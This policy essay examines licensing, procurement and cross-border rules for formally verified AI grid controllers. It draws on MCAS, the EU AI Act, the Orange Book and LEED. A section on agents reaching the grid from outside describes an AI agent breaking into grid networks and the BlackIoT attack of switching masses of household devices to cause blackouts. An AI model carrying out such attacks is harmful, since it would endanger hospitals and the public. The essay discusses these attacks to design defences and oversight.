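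MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, met its software requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented them. Trying to verify the whole aircraft might have helped. If Boeing had tried to prove that no single sensor fault could push the nose down faster than a distracted crew could correct it, the proof would have failed, and the engineers would have had to ask why. This is a good reason for a licence for an AI grid controller to require specifications about grid voltages and hospitals' power supply, as well as the controller's outputs.

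The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and it delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA. Some FAA officials did not know that, during development, Boeing had let MCAS move the tail about four times as far per activation as first planned.

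Delegation removed some of the people most likely to question the mistaken assumption about pilots, and it meant that a large change to the function did not lead to a full new review. It did not create the assumption, however, and European regulators also approved the aircraft. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

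A grid regulator should do the hazard analysis itself, even if it delegates the routine checks. It should also test the operator's staff under realistic conditions, because an engineer who takes over from the AI in ten seconds during a quiet drill may take several minutes when forty alarms are sounding.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a licence. It treats AI that is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk. Providers, usually the developers, must manage risks, keep documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but for infrastructure they will now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*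 (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready.

Under Article 43 of the original EU AI Act, a provider of AI for critical infrastructure checks its own compliance and does not need an outside body. The amendments of July 2026 seem to have kept this rule, since none of the main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) would remove it. Those changes are later deadlines, new prohibitions, broader permission to process personal data when looking for bias, and more enforcement power for the EU's AI Office.

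The Act might not cover the grid controller. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A supplier could argue that the grid needs its controller to function, so the controller is not a safety component. But the main text is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. The preamble also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so the verified firewall from ARIA's program would not count as high-risk.

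The guidance from CISA and its partners is more cautious about the technology but voluntary. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. It advises operators to test new systems away from live equipment first, limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, set safe operating bounds, and define thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. It also acknowledges that current international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial plants.

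Keeping a human in the loop may be difficult when a controller acts every minute. The guidance itself warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. An engineer who has to approve 1,440 commands a day will probably stop reading them, while a verified filter checks every command the same way.

Montana has a law on AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it requires little. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a company that gives AI this control must write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognized framework, and a plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original bill also required the company to be able to disable the AI and return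 control to people within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement, which is one of the most useful a licence could contain.

Illinois regulates frontier model developers rather than the infrastructure. Its Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance, so passing it does not amount to approval of a model before release. California's new laws regulate auditors but do not require developers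 to hire one.

| Rule | Who has to act | When | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider | Before sale or use, from December 2027 | A self-assessment with documentation |
| Joint guidance | Operator, voluntarily | Before and during use | Tests, operating bounds and a fallback |
| Montana | Company that deploys the AI | After deployment | A risk management policy |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | An independent compliance audit |

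None of them requires a quantitative safety guarantee. The EU Act comes closest because it requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are, but a controller that chooses the right command 99.9 percent of the time could still black out a city. The joint guidance includes an invented example of an AI system that predicts when a generator will fail. The example sets targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, but gives no figure for false alarms, which should be "rare".

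CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares US state bills and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. A rule requiring a bound on the probability of harm would be far from current practice for frontier models, though it would be much more familiar to nuclear regulators.

### Approval for general models

Two proposals would go further by requiring approval for powerful models wherever people use them. Aguirre sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is weak in all three needs no approval. If it is strong in one, the requirements depend on its use. If it is strong in two, the developer must register before training it, then use a safety case and independent audits to persuade national authorities that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level. A system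 that is strong in all three needs approval before training starts, and its developer must guarantee that the risk stays below the limit. Aguirre would prohibit systems above a set amount of computing power until countries agreed otherwise.

The grid controller acts by itself but does only one job, so it would probably fall into one of the two middle tiers. A general agent that ran the grid would face the strictest approval short of a ban. Aguirre's plan requires a quantitative guarantee at that level, which current law does not. Nobody can yet provide one for a general agent, so the requirement would in effect be a moratorium. Aguirre wants that result, but legislators should also understand it before voting for the tiers.

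In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a lighter system. He compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse their release. Qualified outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Amodei had previously favored transparency rules because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and an early law might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

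The company's accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) is more tentative. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Legislators could let an agency fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first, and it could act only on listed violations. These include a missing report, an evaluator without enough access, and a finding of "significant risk of catastrophic harm", though the framework does not put a number on "significant".

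Anthropic's options are weaker than the aviation model. A new aircraft may not carry passengers until the FAA approves it, so a regulator with doubts can wait. Under Anthropic's options, the developer may release its model unless the agency finds a violation and acts on it, so an overworked agency would tend to let models through. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a release.

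### The case against licensing

Regulators sometimes serve the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and the FAA, which relied on Boeing, seems to have been too close to it. Critics could also reasonably be suspicious of a plan for regulating AI written by a leading AI company. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random, much as the regulator in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors. Machine-checkable evidence also helps, because if the regulator publishes the specification and the certificate, a rival or a university can rerun the checker and show that an approval was wrong, though grid operators may need to keep some details from attackers.

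Licences also protect established firms. If approval costs £3 million, that is £60,000 per customer for a supplier with fifty customers, but £1 million per customer for a newcomer with three. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds exempt small developers, but a similar exemption would be dangerous for infrastructure, because a small company's controller can black out a city just as a large company's can. It would be better to lower the cost of approval. The regulator could publish a shared world model of the grid and free checking tools, so that each newcomer would have to prove only what was specific to its own product.

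A slow regulator can keep a safer product off the market. Angle-of-attack indicators warn pilots of small aircraft that a stall is near. In 2014, the FAA acknowledged that the effort and cost of getting approval had limited the use of these devices, and it created a simpler route for them. In fields that AI will speed up, including energy, Amodei worries more about slow regulation than about missed risks. Kierans and colleagues, by contrast, think strict documentation rules helped innovation in aviation software by reducing uncertainty over liability, but this is hard to test without a comparable industry that had no such rules.

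The cost of delaying a license depends on what runs the grid in the meantime. In the earlier example, verification cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If the unverified system stays in service while the regulator studies its replacement, each year of delay adds $90 million of expected damage. If the grid still uses older software with a 0.6 percent chance of the accident, each year of delay adds only $2 million. The regulator should therefore apply the rule to unverified AI already in service at least as quickly as to new systems. It could also let a new controller advise engineers during the review, as long as they can ignore its advice.

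The most serious objection is that regulators do not have the necessary expertise. Amodei mentions Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes in its review of OpenAI's plan that most of what the system would need "has yet to be built", including the institutions that would assess models. Anthropic also concedes that there is no mature group of independent evaluators.

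Regulators can hire experts to assess a narrow system, as Canada's nuclear regulator did in the late 1980s. It doubted the software meant to shut down the reactors at the new Darlington plant in Ontario, so it brought in David Parnas, a leading software researcher. Before the regulator approved the software, the plant's owner had to compare the code with mathematical tables of its requirements, and the regulator still wanted it redesigned later. The work was slow and expensive, but the program was small enough for people to check by hand.

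The grid controller is similar. Energy regulators already employ people who understand voltage, and they could hire a few specialists in proof. Licensing therefore looks practical for narrow controllers and filters. Nobody can yet write a full specification for a general agent, so licensing one can currently only mean testing it, auditing it or banning it.

### Agents that reach the grid from outside

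A sector licence applies to what the operator installs, but a general agent could affect the grid in many ways without being installed there. An engineer might paste a repair schedule written by the agent into the control room's system. The agent might also find a flaw in the network and break in, and the regulator would then have no licence to revoke. Amodei cites his company's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that frontier models can now threaten critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

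The EU AI Act partly addresses this by regulating models as well as uses. Kierans and colleagues explain that its high-risk category depends on what a system is for, whereas a general-purpose model can pose "systemic risk" because of what it can do. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. An operator that gives a general-purpose agent a safety job on the grid can also take on the provider's legal duties, even though the developer never intended that use. Neither rule stops an agent from breaking in, but the capability rule at least requires someone to examine the model beforehand.

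The grid's own licence can still control access to its network. It could require every command to pass through the verified filter, whether from an engineer, the licensed controller or an intruder. The filter would block some of an attacker's bad commands, unless the attacker could reach the switches by another route. CISA recommends sending data out of the plant's network for AI systems to use, without giving those systems standing access to the network. An AI agent in the office could then read last night's voltages but could not send a command to a switch.

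These measures do not help against an agent that acts through customers' equipment. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated an attacker who took over many air conditioners, water heaters and other high-power devices and switched them all at once. The sudden change in demand could cause a blackout without the attacker touching the grid's control systems. An agent that managed heating for a million homes could do the same by accident, for example by reacting to a drop in the price of electricity.

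A regulator could limit how quickly large groups of devices may change their electricity demand. Britain already has such a rule for home car chargers, which by default must wait a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a signal. The delay spreads out the change in demand whether the signal comes from a timer, a power company or an AI agent.

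## Can government purchasing create a market for verified AI?

Governments run water systems, hospitals and some electricity grids, and they can require verified AI there without restricting what anyone else buys. A purchasing rule can also persuade suppliers to verify the products they sell to private firms. American and British defense ministries tried this with software from the 1980s onward and mostly failed to create a wider market. A similar policy for green buildings in California seems to have worked.

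### Requirements, preferences and promises

Under a minimum requirement, the government considers only verified products. Under a price preference, it considers every bid but scores the verified ones as if they were cheaper. Under an advance purchase commitment, it promises to buy a set quantity at a set price if someone develops a product that meets its specification.

Suppose a publicly owned grid operator receives a bid of £1 million for an unverified controller and one of £1.15 million for a verified controller. If the rules give verified bids a 20 percent discount, the operator scores the verified bid at £920,000, and that bid wins. The operator still pays £1.15 million, because the discount applies only to scoring.

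With a 20 percent discount applied to its price during evaluation, a verified bid would beat a £1 million unverified bid at any price below £1.25 million, which is a 25 percent premium. A verified supplier that expects no verified rival therefore has good reason to bid just under £1.25 million. If the verified bid is £1.15 million, the unverified supplier can still win by cutting its price below £920,000.

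A minimum requirement, unlike a preference, does not limit how much extra the buyer pays for verification. If only one supplier has a verified controller, the operator has little protection against a high price, and if no supplier has one, the operator gets no controller at all. With a preference, the operator would buy the unverified product instead. Buying unverified is sensible for software that schedules meetings, but much less so for software that could black out a city.

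### When government sales repay the cost

The supplier pays for most of the verification before it sells anything. Suppose it spends £6 million to verify the controller, and each copy then costs the same to deliver as an unverified one. A sale at £1.15 million brings in £150,000 more than a sale of the unverified product, so the supplier needs 40 such sales to recover the £6 million. Suppose also that public and private buyers together will sign 200 contracts over the product's life.

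| Government share of contracts | Government contracts | Total premium at £150,000 each | Premium needed if only the government pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 | £1.5 million | £600,000 |
| 20 percent | 40 | £6 million | £150,000 |
| 50 percent | 100 | £15 million | £60,000 |

If the government signs 5 percent of the 200 contracts, it would have to pay a premium of £600,000 on each to cover the cost of verification, but the 20 percent discount allows a premium of at most £250,000. The government would have to sign at least 24 contracts to cover the cost alone. If it signs fewer, some private buyers must also pay for verification. For example, if ten public buyers pay the £150,000 premium, 30 private buyers must pay it too.

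A minimum requirement can drive suppliers away when the government accounts for a small share of sales. Suppose the supplier makes an ordinary profit of £100,000 on each contract. Ten government contracts would bring in £2.5 million in profits and premiums, but the supplier would have to spend £6 million on verification. Unless private buyers made up the difference, it would do better to stop selling to the government.

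Competition can also discourage suppliers from verifying their controllers. If two suppliers do so and split 40 government contracts, each collects £3 million and neither recovers its costs. Each may foresee this and wait for the other to give up. The government could remove some of this uncertainty by committing in advance to buy 40 controllers from the first supplier to qualify, and it would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. But the supplier would want payment for bearing the risk of failure. If it thought verification had an even chance of working, it would need a premium of £300,000 on each controller to break even on average.

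The best-known commitment of this kind came in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies were already far along in developing those vaccines, so the case is better evidence that a commitment can get factories built than that it can produce an invention. This makes it a weaker precedent for a verified national grid controller, which still requires some invention.

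The buyer also has to define the product in advance, which the US Department of Defense failed to do in the 1970s. In late 1976 it chose a team led by Western Union to build Autodin II, a network for classified messages that was to have a formally verified security kernel. The request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or the requirements for formal specification and verification, and a dispute over the definition of "formal specification" went to court. The system fell two and a half years behind schedule, and the department canceled it in 1982 in favor of a more conventional design based on encryption. A commitment to buy "verified AI" without the kind of definition set out earlier could end the same way.

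### Why few products reached the Orange Book's top class

The American government's most ambitious attempt to get verified software from ordinary vendors began in August 1983, when a computer security center within the National Security Agency published criteria for grading commercial operating systems, known as the Orange Book. The Department of Defense reissued it as a standard in 1985. Systems in class C2 had to let users control access to their files and keep records of users' actions. Systems in class B1 and above also had to enforce military secrecy labels, so that a program reading secret data could not write it where an uncleared user could see it.

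The top class, A1, was for verified designs. The vendor had to use an approved verification tool to show that the system's specification was consistent with a mathematical model of security. The vendor did not have to prove that the code matched the specification, so an A1 rating required less than the later proof of seL4. The center had planned a higher class, A2, for verified code, but never introduced it.

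*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at C2 or B1.

The Air Force's original plan was closer to a purchase commitment. In 1972, a panel of experts estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing $100 million a year. Lipner points out that the panel assumed the government would finish the research and then ask suppliers to bid. In the late 1970s, Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the strategy so that vendors would put security into their normal commercial products and the government would grade the results. Vendors disliked this less than building to government specifications, but they had to guess how many high-grade systems anyone would buy.

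They had reason to be doubtful. Agencies would ask for strong security in a tender and then weaken or waive the requirement. Evaluation could take years, and by then cheaper products without a high rating were also faster and more up to date. Low sales kept prices high, which discouraged buyers further.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, aimed for A1 anyway. It planned a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full field tests did not start until late 1989. By then, the VAX model it was designed for was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The developers had left out Ethernet support to save time, which potential users criticized, and many customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. The kernel did well in its field tests, and the team was confident it could earn A1.

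DEC canceled the project in 1990, and weak demand seems to have been the decisive cause. Lipner, the manager who made the decision, blames an insufficient market, although some of the people involved thought there were enough potential users. Export controls made the market smaller. Companies needed permission to sell B3 and A1 systems abroad, and DEC expected this to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The delay also reduced demand by leaving DEC with an outdated product. DEC had plans to modernize the kernel but was not convinced that sales would ever repay the work.

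Honeywell's SCOMP was the first product to earn an A1 rating, but the company sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When Honeywell moved the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, the class below. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3. Extra sales had to cover the cost of the proof, and most buyers who wanted a secure system were content with B3.

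By contrast, the System Development Corporation got an A1 rating for Blacker, a set of devices for securing the military's data network. It began the work in 1984 and received the rating in 1991, after five years of detailed evaluation. Blacker was built for that network, so it did not depend on commercial customers as DEC's kernel did.

### Problems with the grading

The criteria also discouraged vendors. An early draft had named example systems for each class, but the center removed them, so evaluators had to interpret the text without real products to compare. Lipner writes that IBM's RACF, which the draft had listed as a candidate for C2, received only C1 because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones.

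Evaluators also asked for extensive design documents at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required little documentation. To satisfy the evaluators, vendors hired people to write documents that the programmers never used. In an online discussion in 1988, one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". A supplier cannot budget for a standard like that. A machine-checkable certificate would remove some of the discretion, but officials could still keep changing their minds about the world model.

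The larger mistake was to misjudge what customers wanted. The center's staff expected commercial buyers to value secrecy labels and saw B1 as a first step toward the higher classes. But banks cared more about unauthorized changes to their data than about keeping secrets at several levels. Even the armed forces had trouble with the idea. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which a military message system based on the model was almost unusable, and a proof that the system obeyed the model would not have made it easier to use.

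The government had more success when it set a less demanding requirement. A 1987 policy, promoted under the slogan "C2 by '92", directed agencies to use C2 systems for national security information. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, and agencies then found it hard to buy one that had not been. The number of evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline.

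It is less clear that this made computers safer. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway. The Orange Book's international successor at first used similar evaluations. Researchers looking for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014 the American body in charge concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost.

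### Formal methods and Ada in defense contracts

Britain's Ministry of Defence used its contracts to require verification. Its 1991 standard for safety software, Defence Standard 00-55, called for formal methods. One of the first systems built to the standard was SHOLIS, which shows a ship's crew whether conditions are safe for helicopters to land or take off.

In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), Steve King and colleagues report that the SHOLIS developers carried out about 150 proofs about the specification and design and checked about 9,000 logical conditions on the code. The proofs about the specification found faults more efficiently than any of the testing. Some of the researchers worked for Praxis, the company that built the system, so an independent study would be more convincing. Still, Praxis delivered the kind of product that the Orange Book had attracted only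 in small numbers.

Britain's Ministry of Defence could get formally verified software under its standard 00-55 because it was paying for custom work. Praxis, for example, did not have to find other customers for the helicopter landing system it built for the ministry. For the same reason, the standard did little to create a commercial market. In 2004 the ministry replaced 00-55 with a broader standard that required suppliers to argue that their systems were safe but gave them more freedom in how to do so. This made it easier to buy commercial products whose makers had never used formal methods.

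The Pentagon's Ada mandate shows how a buyer can lose influence as the private market grows. In the 1970s, the Pentagon's software was written in hundreds of programming languages and dialects, which made it expensive to maintain. The Pentagon sponsored a new language, Ada, designed to catch more errors before a program runs, and told its contractors to use it. Congress made this a legal requirement from 1991, except where Ada was not cost-effective. By the mid-1990s, the number of languages in use had fallen to a few dozen.

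Commercial programmers mostly chose C and C++ over Ada. Those languages had more trained programmers and more tools, so defense contractors had good reasons to ask for exemptions. In 1997 a National Research Council committee recommended a much narrower requirement in *Ada and Beyond*, and the Pentagon ended the general mandate that year. Ada survived in aircraft and railways, where failures have serious consequences. SPARK, a version of Ada designed for formal proof, is still in use, and Praxis wrote SHOLIS in it. The mandate therefore helped sustain a useful verification tool, but it did not change how most companies write software.

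### Airbags and green buildings

In the mid-1980s, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags. American carmakers had resisted airbags for years. The order gave Ford a customer and let the government observe the airbags in use, but it was tiny compared with the roughly 11 million new cars Americans were buying each year.

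Regulation probably mattered much more. In 1984 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, meaning airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars by 1990, and Congress required airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s. Nobody can tell how much the Tempos sped this up, but they made it harder to argue that airbags were impractical. A government could likewise install a first verified controller on a public grid to show that such controllers are practical before requiring them everywhere.

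The effect of green-building rules is easier to measure. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet an environmental standard, usually Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED). *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether private developers adopted the standard anyway, using data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Because cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, the study compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses, a measure of environmental preferences.

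Private developers in the adopting cities registered 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED certification, an increase of about 30 percent. The governments themselves registered only 0.56 more. Private registrations also rose by about 12 percent in neighboring cities that had no such rule, which makes it less likely that favorable treatment by local planning officials alone explains the result.

The result for the adopting cities is weaker than the 30 percent figure suggests. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities over time, the increase in adopting cities was no longer statistically significant, although the increase in neighboring cities remained so. Even with matching, some other difference between the cities could explain the increase.

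They argue that the rules broke a deadlock. Developers were reluctant to plan green buildings until enough architects and contractors knew the standard, but architects and contractors had little reason to learn it until developers asked for it. A guaranteed supply of public projects gave both groups a reason to start. About nine more professionals a year passed the LEED exam in adopting cities. The effect was not larger in greener cities, as we would expect if the rules had worked mainly by making people aware of LEED.

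Verified AI has a similar deadlock. Few engineers can write a formal specification for a power grid, and few grid operators ask for one, partly because nobody offers one. A series of public contracts could give engineers a reason to learn how. They could then work for private operators too, much as LEED professionals worked across city borders.

### What made private buyers follow

Private developers also had their own reasons to want LEED certification. Studies that Simcoe and Toffel cite found that certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent more in rent. The extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project, although better materials could add much more. Government was a large customer, accounting for 26 percent of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government buys little, the direct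 benefits are few, or the technology is already mature.

An A1 operating system met almost none of these conditions. It cost far more to produce, arrived years late and gave most private buyers protection they did not need. C2 required much smaller changes, which vendors could make to the same product they sold to everyone.

A verified filter between an AI agent and a grid's switches looks closer to C2 in cost and to LEED in its benefits. A developer could fit it to several controllers, and private operators have their own reasons to prevent blackouts, especially if they are liable for them. A verified controller for an entire national grid would be much more like DEC's kernel. If it took nine years to develop, the batteries, data centers and software around it would have changed by the time it was finished.

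Governments may also have enough buying power in this market. In the United States, about 2,000 publicly owned utilities serve roughly one in seven electricity customers. Most are small, and few could afford to write a specification alone. If they bought a filter together, they could share that cost and offer suppliers a much larger first order.

LEED also shows that a certificate can spread without delivering everything buyers expect. Developers earn points mainly for design features, some as cheap as bike racks, and Simcoe and Toffel describe the evidence on operating costs as mixed. They also mention a risk that suppliers will aim just above the threshold. A rule that rewards any "verified" controller could produce many proofs of easy properties, so the purchaser should name the property it wants proved.

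### What American governments ask of AI suppliers

Federal agencies are probably too small a customer to make a frontier developer redesign its main model, though they could be a large customer for a specialized controller. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) puts federal contracts at more than $760 billion a year, with only $3.3 billion for AI in 2022. Federal AI spending has surely grown since then, but so has the private market.

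Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main federal rules. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to protect their data, avoid dependence on one vendor and write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance. M-25-21 requires testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it runs safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as power grids. A federal power agency that bought the grid controller would therefore have to test it before use, but these rules would not make the agency prefer the controller with a proof.

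Schoemaker criticized an earlier version of the federal rules for treating a robot arm that sorts goods on an assembly line like the guidance system of a missile. He wanted more risk levels, with expensive verification only at the higher ones. The 2025 rules still have only one high-impact category, so his criticism still applies. A higher category that requires verification could cover systems that can cause a disaster before a person has time to react.

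The other memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to language models. Agencies must require vendors to follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors support their claims of compliance with documents such as a description of the model and an acceptable-use policy. The government is using its purchasing power to influence how models behave, as supporters of verification want it to do for safety. But neutrality is even harder to specify formally than safety, and a vendor's description of its own model is weak evidence that the model is neutral or safe.

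The Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity shows the risk of relying on vendors' own claims. It originally let contractors declare that they met its security rules. Schoemaker reports that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they failed many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. The department then proposed outside certification for 221,286 vendors, but cut the number to 78,085 after vendors and some agencies objected. It began phasing the revised program into contracts in November 2025.

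Outside certification costs a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. The $22,700 difference is about 2 percent of a $1 million contract but 45 percent of a $50,000 one. Machine-checkable proofs would lower this cost, and agencies could lower it further by sharing their reviews of specifications and world models.

California also relies on vendors' explanations. In March 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop certifications in which AI vendors would describe their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. A supplier of an AI grid controller could comply without explaining how the controller keeps voltage within safe limits.

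Some developers also let the government test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to do this in August 2024 with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These agreements are voluntary, and a developer does not need one to win a federal contract. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for safety reviews before federal contracts, which would bring pre-release testing closer to a minimum requirement. Such reviews would favor audited systems over untested ones, but they would give verified systems a further advantage only if reviewers gave extra credit for a proof or a quantitative bound.

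Federal purchasing rules already let agencies pay more for a technically better bid if they say in advance what they will reward and can justify the extra cost. An agency could therefore announce, without a new law, that it will give points for a certificate that a bidder's rivals can check. Continuing to reward certificates year after year is harder, and suppliers may doubt that agencies will do it because they saw how easily agencies dropped their requirements in the 1980s.

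### When the buyer wants fewer limits

In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power against a supplier's safety limits. The previous year it had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for Google, OpenAI and xAI. It then demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do.

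In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. But in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

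The label threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of one contract, because it could also stop defense contractors from using the company's models in their military work. Such pressure can work even when the government's own purchases are a small part of a developer's sales. A government could, in principle, use it to demand verification, but suppliers would then have to worry about what the next administration might demand.

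The GSA proposed similar terms for civilian agencies in March 2026. Its draft clause would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and bar the systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Read strictly, the clause could prohibit a useful safety feature, such as a filter that blocks an official's order to disconnect a hospital. To keep such a feature, the contract would have to treat it as part of the government's specification rather than the vendor's policy.

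In March, California ordered officials to make their own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk. A developer that loses federal business over a safety limit might then keep its state contracts. But verification does not determine which limits a buyer should want. The Pentagon could order a weapon with a correct proof that it attacks only the targets in its specification, even if the weapon does not need a person to approve each attack.

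## Can domestic rules reach foreign suppliers?

A grid operator can buy its controller from a supplier with no office, staff or assets in the operator's country. Whether a domestic rule reaches that supplier depends mainly on what the rule regulates. If British law bans connecting an unverified controller to the grid, it binds a supplier in Seoul as much as one in Sheffield, because both want to sell to British customers. If the law instead regulates how developers train and test their models, it binds only those that work in Britain.

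| Situation | British rule on sale or use | British rule on development |
|---|---|---|
| A Korean firm sells controllers to British operators | Applies | Does not apply |
| A British firm competes for a contract in Brazil | Does not apply, so the firm can offer an unverified controller | Applies, and raises the firm's costs but not its rivals' |
| A British firm moves its laboratory abroad and keeps selling to Britain | Still applies | No longer applies |

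Rules on development therefore risk leakage, in which the regulated activity moves to places where the rules do not apply. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely avoids this by regulating sales. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a guide by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the act covers any company that puts products with digital elements on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. Companies must comply fully by December 2027 or risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of global turnover.

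A legislature can often replace a rule on how a system is developed with a rule on its sale, by requiring evidence with the product instead of sending inspectors to the laboratory. Machine-checkable certificates suit this well, because a regulator can rerun the checking program without visiting or trusting the foreign developer. The regulator would still need the developer's engineers to explain their world model.

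### Would other countries get the verified version too?

British law does not control what the Korean firm sells in Brazil. Even so, companies sometimes follow a strict rule everywhere because one product costs less to make than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on world markets. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes her view that "market forces alone are often sufficient" to make an EU standard global. Her theory has five conditions:

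1. the market is so large that firms will not abandon it;
2. the regulator has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules;
3. the rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
4. the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital;
5. firms cannot cheaply make separate versions for different markets.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) reworked these conditions and applied them to the draft EU AI Act. They expected companies to extend some of its requirements worldwide, particularly for medical devices. They thought this much less likely for water and electricity, where markets are regional.

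The EU has more influence over foreign suppliers than Britain or a single American state because its market is larger. Its share of world sales also matters, because a firm that earns most of its money elsewhere has more reason to build a separate version for the EU. Most grid operators work in one country, but the companies that sell them control equipment are often multinationals. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that rules for regional industries could still spread through global vendors like these.

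The EU also has strong legal powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. But the Commission has little experience reviewing proofs and world models. Suppliers would be more likely to leave the EU market if, like vendors under the Orange Book, they could not predict what reviewers would accept.

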